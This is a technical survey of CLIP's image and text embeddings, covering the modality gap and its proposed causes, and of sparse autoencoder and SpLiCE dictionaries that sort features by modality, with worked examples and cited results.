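# Single-modality and shared features in sparse dictionaries of CLIP embeddings, and their relation to the gap between image and text

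## How CLIP embeddings and sparse dictionaries work

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns an image or a short text into a vector of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that a photograph's embedding is closer to that of a fitting caption than to those of other captions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on these embeddings. It rebuilds each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as dogs or the colour red. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries on images and captions together and found that most directions were used almost only for images or almost only for texts. That is odd, because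 CLIP is meant to connect the two kinds of input, or modalities, and it raises the question of how much of the split comes from CLIP and how much from the dictionary method.

### CLIP's training and its uses

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together on them, one for images and one for texts. Each network ends in its own matrix, which maps the output into a shared space. CLIP then divides every vector by its length, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them, therefore equals their dot product. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

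Training goes through the pairs in batches of N = 32,768. A batch allows N² pairings of an image with a text, and only N of them are real. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image i and $y_i$ for the embedding of its text. The contrastive loss, in the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

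The first fraction is the probability of the matching text for image i, computed by applying a softmax to the image's similarities with all N texts. The second is the probability of the matching image for text i, computed the same way over all N images. The loss falls as these probabilities approach 1.

The factor t is the inverse of the temperature. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which makes t about 14, and let training adjust it. They capped t at 100 to keep training stable. The factor matters because CLIP's similarities differ by small amounts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of 0.283 between images and the names of their classes, and of 0.185 between images and random class names. With t = 1, this difference would give the right name 1.1 times the weight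 of a wrong one. With t = 14 the ratio is about 4, and with t = 100 it is about 18,000.

This loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so raising every similarity in the batch by the same amount would not change it. A matching image and text can therefore stay far apart, and they do, since a cosine of 0.283 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. Zhai and colleagues' SigLIP model replaces the softmax by classifying each pair separately as matching or not, but *BiCLIP* (2026) points out that SigLIP still has a gap.

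Retrieval is the use of CLIP closest to its training task. A program embeds a caption, ranks a collection of images by their cosine similarity to it, and returns the closest matches. It can also rank captions for a given image. Recall@k is the share of queries whose correct match is among the first k results. It tends to be lower for larger collections because they contain more wrong candidates. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, used collections of 256 image–caption pairs and averaged recall over both directions. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions, one of the smaller CLIP models reached a recall@1 of 71% and a recall@5 of 95%.

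CLIP can also classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the program picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues was right 76.2% of the time. This matches the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The wording of the sentences affects accuracy because the text encoder receives no other information about the class, and a word like "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine. Using "A photo of a [class name]." instead of the class name alone added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

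### Embeddings as sums of directions

In zero-shot classification, each class is a fixed direction, and the classifier measures how far an image's embedding extends along it, whatever else is in the picture. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats this as a constraint on the geometry of the embeddings. For one set of text directions to recognise dogs on beaches, dogs in kitchens and cats on beaches, the dog part of an embedding has to add to the place part without changing it.

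Dictionary methods assume that the embedding of a dog on a beach is roughly a weighted sum of a dog direction, a beach direction, and a few others. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more at nearly right angles. These interfere little as long as each embedding uses only a few, so a dictionary can have many more directions than the space has dimensions. Because an SAE assumes the hypothesis, it will return a list of directions even where the hypothesis fails.

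### The sparse autoencoder

Let x be an embedding and let the dictionary hold m directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, each of length one. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used for language models, and that work on CLIP has largely kept, the SAE computes

$$z = \Pi\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the embedding x, multiplies the result by a matrix W with one row per feature, and adds a second offset c, which some versions leave out. This gives every feature a raw score. The sparsity step Π sets nearly all of the scores to zero, which produces the sparse code z, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature i. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, adds up the results and adds b back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training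 adjusts W, the directions and the offsets to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ over a large set of embeddings. The standard SAE receives one vector at a time, with no label for its modality and no link to the matching caption or image, so nothing in its loss favours features that images and texts share.

ReLU and TopK are two common sparsity steps. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps the positive ones. Since many scores may be positive, training has to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. As Gao and colleagues point out, this penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, and its strength has to be tuned. TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the k largest scores of each embedding and setting the rest to zero.

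BatchTopK comes from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It takes a batch of n embeddings and keeps the n × k largest scores in the whole batch, so that k holds only on average. On a small language model the number of active features per input ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection, because the code of one embedding should not depend on its neighbours in a batch. During training, though, images and texts in a mixed batch draw on one common budget of activations. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared several dictionary methods on four vision-language models and chose BatchTopK, which came out slightly ahead. (Some later dictionaries select their features one after another instead, by a procedure named matching pursuit.)

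A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a space of three dimensions and four features:

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, for dogs
- $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, for beaches
- $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, for some quality that is stronger in captions than in photographs
- $d_4 = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$, for wolves

In three dimensions, a fourth direction cannot be at right angles to the other three, so the wolf feature overlaps with the dog feature. In this example, a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding x = (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), which has length one. The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so the raw scores are the four dot products: 0.80, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.10. TopK with k = 2 keeps the two largest, so the code is z = (0.8, 0.48, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.48, 0). The squared error is 0.36², or about 0.13. ReLU would have kept all four features because their scores are all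 positive.

### Measuring a dictionary

Two numbers describe the basic trade-off. One is the average count of active features per embedding. The other is R², which compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average embedding $\bar{x}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

averaged over the dataset. If the average embedding in the toy case is (0.2, 0.08, 0.16), the denominator is 0.56 and R² for the photograph is 0.77. Dhimoïla and colleagues obtained values of this order on real CLIP embeddings:

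| Sparsity step | R² with 8 features per dimension, about 20 active | R² with 64 features per dimension, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| TopK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Allowing more active features improves accuracy, but each additional feature helps less. Pach and colleagues trained on image embeddings alone and obtained an R² of 31.3% with one active feature, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50.

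A high R² is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every embedding perfectly, using a single feature for each, if it held one direction for every possible input, but it would explain nothing. In a dataset of images and texts, the distance between the image and text embeddings is also part of the variation, so some of a dictionary's R² comes from just representing the modality correctly. Whether features correspond to concepts has to be checked separately. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) confirmed more than 120 concepts in a CLIP dictionary, but other features matched no simple concept in the vocabulary it used.

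Features also differ enormously in how often and how strongly they activate, which is summarized by their energy. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a feature's energy as its average activation over a dataset. In one of their dictionaries, 512 of the 4,096 features held about 99% of the total energy, so counting features equally can give a very different result from weighting them by energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues average the square of the activation instead, which gives more weight to rare, strong features. Suppose one feature activates at 0.1 on every embedding and another activates at 1 on every twentieth. The constant feature has twice the energy of the rare one by the first definition (0.1 against 0.05), but only a fifth by the second (0.01 against 0.05).

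Some features end up with no energy. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated over 10 million inputs. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of the features in a dictionary died. To prevent this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. With both steps, only 7% of features were dead in their largest SAE. *CFM* (2026) used a similar loss term on CLIP embeddings of image patches and ended with fewer than 10 dead features out of 8,192, with 12 active features per patch and an R² of about 73%.

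A feature's raw score has a constant part, which comes from the average of all inputs, and a part that depends on the particular input. If the constant part is much larger, the ranking of the features hardly changes between inputs, so TopK keeps selecting the same features and others die. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates that, in the limit where the same features are selected for every input, 99.2% of features die with 8,192 features and k = 64. The offset b can cancel one average, but the modality gap gives images and texts different averages, and a single vector cannot cancel both. The remainder raises some features' scores for all images and lowers them for all texts, or the reverse.

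### What a feature activates on and what information it carries

Because of this leftover, we need to distinguish which modalities activate a feature from what information it carries. Dhimoïla and colleagues use separate terms for the two. They call a feature unimodal if it activates only for images or only for texts, and bimodal if it activates for both. They call its information modality-specific if it concerns one modality alone, such as the fact that a picture is badly cropped, and cross-modal if it helps to match images with texts.

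In the toy dictionary, a feature can be active only for images even though its direction contributes to the similarity between images and captions. Suppose the caption "a dog on a beach" has the embedding y = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). Its raw scores are 0.48, 0.36, 0.80 and 0, and TopK keeps the third feature and the dog feature. It drops the beach feature, although the embedding has a component of 0.36 along the beach direction. If this happened throughout a dataset, the beach feature would count as image-only, with a modality score (the share of its energy that comes from images) of 1. Yet the beach direction accounts for 0.17 of the total similarity of 0.84 between photograph and caption. It is also at about 78 degrees to the difference between the two embeddings, so it does little to distinguish the photograph from the caption.

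Papadimitriou and colleagues propose the same mechanism for real dictionaries. They found many features that activate for one modality even though their directions barely separate images from texts. They suggest that one modality gives such a feature slightly higher raw scores, so the sparsity step keeps the feature active for that modality and sets it to zero for the other.

A feature can also be perfectly bimodal without helping to tell the right caption from a wrong one. If it has the same activation on every image and every text, it adds the same amount to every similarity. Activation patterns are easy to read off the sparse codes, but finding out what information a feature carries takes an experiment, such as deleting it from the sum and checking whether retrieval gets worse.

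## 2022 to 2026: The gap between image and text embeddings and its causes

The modality gap owes its name to Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*. They found it in CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions, and also in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. They defined the gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

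$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For CLIP this vector has a length of 0.82, on a sphere where no two points are more than 2 apart.

### How matching works despite the gap

A small example shows how a model can have a large gap and still match every image with its caption. Let one coordinate of an embedding depend only on the modality, and let the others depend only on the content. An image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8u), where u is a direction of length one that stands for its concept. The matching caption has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8u). Both vectors have length one, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If unrelated concepts have directions at right angles, the similarities are:

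| Pair | From the modality coordinate | From the concept | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image and its own caption | −0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Two unrelated images | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| An image and an unrelated caption | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

The gap has a length of 1.2, but retrieval makes no mistakes because each image is closer to its own caption than to any other caption by 0.64. The image is also closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption. CLIP's loss never compares two images, so training does not correct this. In a search through a collection of both images and texts, the unrelated image would rank above the caption.

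Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, analyse the general case, with γ and −γ in place of 0.6 and −0.6. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the concept directions of image i and text j, then

$$x_i \cdot y_j = (1-\gamma^2)\,s_{ij} - \gamma^2$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in CLIP's loss. The factor 1 − γ² remains and multiplies the inverse temperature t. With γ = 0.6 and t = 100, the loss equals that of a model without a gap at t = 64. Much of the debate about the gap's causes depends on the fact that widening the gap has the same effect on the loss as lowering t.

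### Distance, separability and shape

The most common measure of the gap is the length of Δ, the distance between the image and text means. It doesn't adjust for how much of the sphere a model's embeddings cover, so the same distance is a larger gap, relative to their spread, when the embeddings form two tight clusters than when they form two broad ones.

Linear separability is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts whether an embedding comes from an image or a text. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, train the classifier on 80% of the embeddings and test it on the rest. Chance is 50%, and 100% means that a flat boundary divides images from texts. The two sets of embeddings can be very close together and still perfectly separable if both vary little in the direction that divides them.

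The image and text distributions can also differ in ways that neither measure captures. For example, if two images lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two captions at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are zero and no straight line separates the images from the captions, yet no image shares a position with a caption.

CLIP's image and text embeddings differ in more than their averages. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) averaged the embeddings of each class in several image datasets, separately for images and texts, and compared how the two sets of averages ranked each class's neighbours. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, CLIP's image and text rankings put about half of all pairs of classes in opposite orders, as two random rankings would. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they disagreed on 34% of pairs.

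Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that before CLIP scales its embeddings to length one, image embeddings lie on one thin ellipsoidal shell and text embeddings on another. The centre of each shell is offset from the origin, by 0.94 times the shell's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for text.

The difference of means, Δ, is much simpler than the difference in shape. Schrodi and colleagues compared the averages coordinate by coordinate and found that most are nearly equal for images and texts, while a few differ greatly. Two of those few are enough to separate COCO images from captions without error. Levi and Gilboa count nine such coordinates, which they call tags, among the 512 of one CLIP model. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, computed the direction along which pooled image and text embeddings vary most. Across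 23 combinations of a dataset and an encoder from the CLIP or SigLIP family, this direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared length of Δ. Δ is a single vector by definition, and in these cases it nearly coincides with the main direction of variation in the data.

In principle, then, a dictionary could represent most of the mean difference with one or two features, without needing thousands of image-only and text-only ones. But the coordinates that carry this difference do more than indicate whether an embedding comes from an image or a text. Schrodi and colleagues found that they vary strongly within one modality and hardly at all within the other, and that setting them to zero sharply reduces retrieval performance.

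### Initialisation and the cone effect

Liang and colleagues traced the beginning of the gap to the untrained networks. Each encoder's outputs lie in a narrow cone. The average cosine between the outputs for two different inputs was 0.56 for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, whereas outputs spread evenly over the sphere would average zero. Even the least similar pairs had a positive cosine. With random weights the cone is narrower still, and the average cosine for an untrained ResNet was 0.99. The effect also appears when the input is random noise, so it cannot come from the data.

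Embeddings fall in a narrow cone largely because of the non-linear activation functions between a network's layers. Small networks without these functions show little of the effect, while two layers with sigmoid activations already give an average cosine of 0.99. Liang and colleagues also prove that a wide random layer with ReLU activations very probably raises the cosine between two inputs, unless it is already close to 1. Different random weights produce different cones. When they initialised one architecture 25 times and gave it the same data, they obtained 25 distinct clusters. CLIP's two encoders have separate random weights at initialisation, so its image and text embeddings are already apart before training.

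Liang and colleagues tested how much this starting position affects the final gap by training two CLIP models on COCO. One started normally, with a gap of 1.19, and ended with a gap of 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The starting position thus affects the size of the final gap, but training produces a large gap even when the initial gap is close to zero.

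Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) ran a stricter test in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders identical initial weights and fed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was one modality and no difference at the start. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches during training, the two sets of embeddings still ended 0.75 apart.

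### The contrastive loss at low temperature

Liang and colleagues also examined whether the loss favours a gap in a trained model. They moved CLIP's images and captions towards each other along Δ and scaled the results back to length one:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i - \lambda\Delta}{\|x_i - \lambda\Delta\|}, \qquad y_i' = \frac{y_i + \lambda\Delta}{\|y_i + \lambda\Delta\|}$$

For each value of λ, they computed the remaining gap and the loss without further training. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the two groups moved closer together. At higher temperatures, this rise gradually disappeared, and a smaller gap gave a lower loss. Fine-tuning also greatly reduced or closed the gap at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, but not at low ones. Because the shift moves all image embeddings by one vector and all text embeddings by its opposite, the experiment shows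 that this move cannot improve CLIP, but leaves open whether rearranging individual embeddings could.

The barrier depends on some images and captions being mismatched. Liang and colleagues simulated six image-text pairs on an ordinary sphere, placing two images closer to each other's captions than to their own. The simulation reproduced the barrier at low temperature, but the barrier disappeared when they corrected the two pairs.

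Mager and colleagues explain why by looking at the loss as the temperature approaches zero. If the right caption has the highest similarity to an image, that image's loss goes to zero. If a wrong caption does, the loss is approximately t times its lead over the right one. Moving all similarities closer to their average therefore reduces the loss from mistakes without changing any ranking.

The factor 1 − γ² from the example has this effect. Suppose that in a model without a gap, a wrong caption leads the right one by 0.02, no other caption comes close, and t is 100. The loss for this image is log(1 + e²), or 2.13. A gap with γ = 0.6 reduces the lead to 0.0128 and the loss to 1.53. For another image, where the right caption leads by 0.2, the same gap raises the loss from about two billionths to three millionths. The gap therefore lowers the overall loss of a model with a few such mistakes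 among many correct matches. But a higher temperature would have the same effect, so the derivation explains why similarities bunch together but does not prove that two separate clusters must form.

Levi and Gilboa observed the same trade-off on real data. They shifted the centre of the image embeddings from 5,000 COCO pairs towards or away from the origin, leaving the text embeddings in place. Moving it towards the origin lowered the loss for correctly matched pairs and raised it for the others, and the total was lowest near the position CLIP had learned. They connect this to captions that fit several images. A batch may contain ten photographs of dogs on beaches, and the loss treats nine of the ten captions as wrong for each photograph. An off-centre shell lets CLIP place common subjects near the average embedding, where similarities to other items differ less, and rare subjects further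 away. They also argue that the gap helps the image and text embeddings represent a subject as equally common.

In *Towards understanding the modality gap in CLIP*, Shi, Welle and colleagues (2023) attribute the gap to training getting stuck in local minima of the loss, which are arrangements that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Their evidence consists of proof-of-concept experiments with points on a three-dimensional sphere.

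Yaras and colleagues instead study how fast the gap changes, assuming that images and texts keep the parallel form of the example. They prove that the gap grows when nearly all pairs are mismatched, as they are at random initialisation. In all 100 randomly initialised CLIP models tested, the gap grew over the first ten training steps, by about 0.15 on average. Once the pairs match, the gap shrinks, but training also raises t, which brings the loss close to zero and leaves little pressure to close the rest of the gap. The gap can then shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/log(time)², which is extremely slow.

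Their experiments support the role of temperature. CLIP models trained from scratch on COCO ended with a gap of 0.294 when the temperature was learned, and gaps of 0.122, 0.033 and 0.019 when it was fixed at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.1. However, the theory doesn't explain the size of the original CLIP's gap. By its formula, the rise of t from 14 to 100 should reduce an initial gap of 1.2 to about 0.02, but CLIP's gap is 0.82. CLIP's training differs from the idealised version in several ways, including the optimiser and the pairs that never match.

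Mistakes cannot explain everything either. Fahim and colleagues trained two image encoders on 2,048 photographs, with the identical photograph as both halves of every pair, and aligned the two sets of embeddings beforehand. Training went on until the loss was zero. The distance of means rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, but linear separability went from 50% to 100%. Set beside the results of Mager and colleagues, this shows how little the distance says about separability:

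| Training run | Distance of means | Linear separability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs, two image encoders | 0.06 | 100% | Fahim and colleagues |
| Distorted digits, temperature 0.01 | 0.75 | 100% | Mager and colleagues |
| Distorted digits, temperature above 0.09 | about 0.07 | about 50% | Mager and colleagues |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO, low learned temperature | 0.88 | 99.98% | Mager and colleagues |
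| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 50.1% | Mager and colleagues |

Fahim and colleagues print their formula with a square. If they applied the square, the distance in the first row is about 0.24, still far below the 0.75 in the second. The change in the last row also lowered image-to-caption recall@1 from 76% to 50%.

Fahim and colleagues suspect that the number of dimensions affects the gap, because the loss leaves much of a high-dimensional sphere unused. When they trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 COCO pairs, the images and texts first formed separate groups, then merged and spread over the sphere. In fine-tuned models with 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, the gap was 0.10, 0.31 and 0.66, respectively.

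### Captions that leave things out

Matches are also imperfect because real captions leave out much of what an image shows, which Schrodi and colleagues call information imbalance. A photograph may show a wet brown dog, two umbrellas and a sailing boat, while its caption reads "a dog on a beach". The photograph doesn't determine which details the caption will mention, so the image encoder can never place it exactly where the caption is. This puts an upper limit on the similarity of matching pairs.

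They tested this with synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes: thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit and between one and five of the attributes, while the images stayed the same. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap was. When the captions named all five, training closed even a large initial gap.

The effect also appeared on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-text pairs from the web. Schrodi and colleagues trained one model on full captions, one on half of each caption and one on a quarter, and the gap was smallest with full captions. Existing models trained on CommonPool, a collection of web data for comparing filtering methods, show the same pattern, though only weakly at large scale. Removing poorly matched pairs reduced the gap from 0.773 to as little as 0.482 at medium scale, but only from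 0.875 to 0.849 at the largest scale.

To explain why a limit on similarity would push images and texts apart, Schrodi and colleagues first suggest that once matching pairs are as close as they can be, the encoders can reduce the loss only by moving wrong pairs further apart. This is incomplete, because a uniform push also separates the matching pairs, and the loss depends only on differences between similarities. Their explanation based on uncertainty is more convincing. When captions are vague, the right predictions are less certain, and a model can soften its predictions by lowering t or by changing the embeddings. Lowering t softens all predictions, while changing the embeddings allows a separate adjustment for each image.

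To check this, they took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, once letting the temperature change and once freezing it. Both runs reached similar uncertainty, but the gap grew considerably more with the frozen temperature, as expected from the exchange between γ and t.

### What the proofs rule out

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) study which arrangement of embeddings gives the lowest possible loss, regardless of how training proceeds. They measure the gap as the angle between the average image direction and the average text direction, and let the number of pairs go to infinity. If the encoders can produce any arrangement, the loss is lowest when each image embedding coincides with its caption's embedding and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere, which leaves no gap. Mager and colleagues also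 find no gap for perfect encoders, where matching pairs have a similarity of 1 and the loss goes to zero as the temperature does.

Yi and colleagues then restrict images and texts to cones of fixed width. They describe each cone by a bell-shaped distribution around a central direction and consider the loss of a pair that lies at the two centres. This loss is lowest when the centres coincide, wherever the cones started. They conclude that the cone effect does not cause the gap. The proof does show that narrow cones do not make a gap optimal. It does not conflict with the experiment in which Liang and colleagues changed the starting position and got a smaller gap, because it covers only the best arrangement, which training may not reach.

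Their third result does produce a gap. If images are confined to one flat subspace through the origin and texts to another, and the angle between the two cannot fall below some minimum, the gap converges to that minimum. Yi and colleagues call this confinement dimension collapse and consider it the true cause of the gap. In CLIP's COCO embeddings, they found some directions in which images do not vary and others in which texts do not. The image and text subspaces partly overlap. The theorem assumes the two subspaces and the minimum angle but does not explain why training would produce them. Low temperature, mistakes and the initial cones could all contribute.

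Most of these explanations are compatible, because the gap can have more than one cause. Random initialisation puts images and texts in different places and affects how far apart they end up. Some matches will always be uncertain because captions can be vague or fit several images, and at low temperature a gap reduces the loss from the resulting mistakes. A gap can also persist because it closes slowly or because training reaches a local minimum, even when a better arrangement would have no gap.

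The stronger claims do conflict with the evidence. Fahim and colleagues obtained perfectly separable embeddings from identical photographs, so information imbalance cannot be necessary for a gap. The gap closed at high temperature in the digit experiment and with complete captions in the synthetic one, which contradicts their proposal that a contrastive loss with two encoders always produces a gap.

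## 2024 to February 2025: The first sparse dictionaries on CLIP and the first sorting of features by modality

Subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding, and the average text embedding from every text embedding, reduces Δ, the difference of means, to zero. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took a similar step in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* to describe images with words. SpLiCE rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the words include "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

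### A dictionary made of words

SpLiCE has a fixed dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder supplies an embedding for each entry. There is no trained sparse encoder either. A solver finds the weights for each image separately, by minimising

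$$\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j \qquad \text{with every } w_j \ge 0$$

Here z is the image embedding, each column of C is the embedding of one dictionary entry, and w holds the weights. A larger λ leaves fewer weights above zero. Bhalla and colleagues usually chose λ so that 5 to 20 weights remained above zero.

They ruled out negative weights because it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. Even when a word has an opposite, CLIP does not place the two in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.72.

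A sum of text embeddings without negative weights cannot reproduce an image embedding. In the earlier example, an image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8u) and its caption has (−0.6, 0.8u). Every text has a negative modality coordinate, so every such sum has one too. The best match for the image is its own caption alone, with a cosine of 0.28. Negative weights could make the coordinate positive, but only by subtracting unrelated concepts. If the concept directions average to zero, centring solves the problem because it leaves 0.8u for both the image and the caption.

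Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average COCO image embedding from each image embedding and the average dictionary entry from each entry, then rescale the results to length one. Before centring, the average cosine similarity on COCO was about 0.3 between two images or two captions, and about 0 between an image and a caption. After centring each modality, all three averages were 0.

These averages cover arbitrary pairs, and they follow almost entirely from the means:

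$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} x_i\cdot y_j=\bar{x}\cdot\bar{y}$$

An average cosine similarity of 0.3 within each modality means that each modality's mean embedding has length 0.55. An average of 0 across modalities puts the two means at right angles, so the gap between them is nearly 0.8, close to the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured on another CLIP model. Subtracting the means brings all three averages to about zero however the embeddings are otherwise arranged, so these zeros are not evidence that the same direction represents dogs in images and in texts.

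To check what centring removes, Bhalla and colleagues applied SpLiCE to the average image embedding. This produced "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", words that describe photographs in general rather than any particular subject. Skipping centring worsened zero-shot accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions.

SpLiCE uses a dictionary of text embeddings, which relies on the assumption that images and texts share concept directions. Bhalla and colleagues state this assumption in a proof that sparse decompositions exist under certain conditions. If each image involves few concepts and the linear representation hypothesis holds, an image's embedding is the sum of a few image directions. If both encoders also give the same embedding for the same concepts, the text direction for dogs can replace the image direction. Bhalla and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient and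 do not claim that they hold exactly. Because every SpLiCE feature is a text embedding, the method could not reveal image-only features even if CLIP had them.

The results only partly support shared directions. With 20 to 35 active concepts, zero-shot accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a set of scenes. The weights also reflect the concepts they are named after. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses and eyewear to zero in photographs of celebrities, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

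Yet the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP, such as lighting or camera angle. Image concepts with their own directions would produce the same pattern. Zero-shot classification ignores any part of an image embedding that is at right angles to all the text embeddings, so it favours a dictionary of text directions.

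### Scoring features by modality

Sorting features by modality requires a dictionary trained on both images and texts. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, He and Wang, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, introduced a score for this sorting. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) published a longer version under the same title in February 2025. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) kept the same three classes and many of the same examples, and added class sizes and a new removal test.

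They compared four sets of features:

- CLIP: the coordinates of the embedding itself, with no dictionary
- DeCLIP: the coordinates of a CLIP variant whose training also compares images with images and texts with texts
- CLIP+SAE: a TopK autoencoder trained to rebuild both image and text embeddings, with 32 active features
- CLIP+NCL: a small network with non-negative outputs, trained with a contrastive loss so that an image and its caption receive similar outputs (NCL stands for non-negative contrastive learning)

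The SAE and the NCL network were trained on about 2.9 million image-text pairs from CC3M, a web dataset. Each has 1,024 features, as many as the embeddings have dimensions, so this SAE is much smaller than most later dictionaries. Which CLIP model produced the embeddings is not entirely clear, because the 2026 appendix names both a ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, and a ResNet50, whose embeddings have 1,024.

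The Modality Dominance Score of feature k is an average over m image-text pairs. In the 2026 version it reads

$$R(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|z^{\text{img}}_{ik}|}{|z^{\text{img}}_{ik}|+|z^{\text{txt}}_{ik}|}$$

where $z^{\text{img}}_{ik}$ is the feature's activation on image i and $z^{\text{txt}}_{ik}$ its activation on the matching text. A feature with an activation of 0.6 on a photograph and 0.2 on the caption gets 0.75 for that pair. Each pair counts equally, however strongly the feature activates, whereas the later modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues compares the feature's average activations.

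The 2025 formula has no absolute values. This doesn't affect the SAE and the NCL network, whose activations are never negative, but the coordinates of CLIP and DeCLIP can be negative. For example, activations of 0.3 and −0.2 would give a share of 3. The change may explain why the 2025 paper describes CLIP's scores as leaning towards text and the 2026 paper describes them as leaning towards images.

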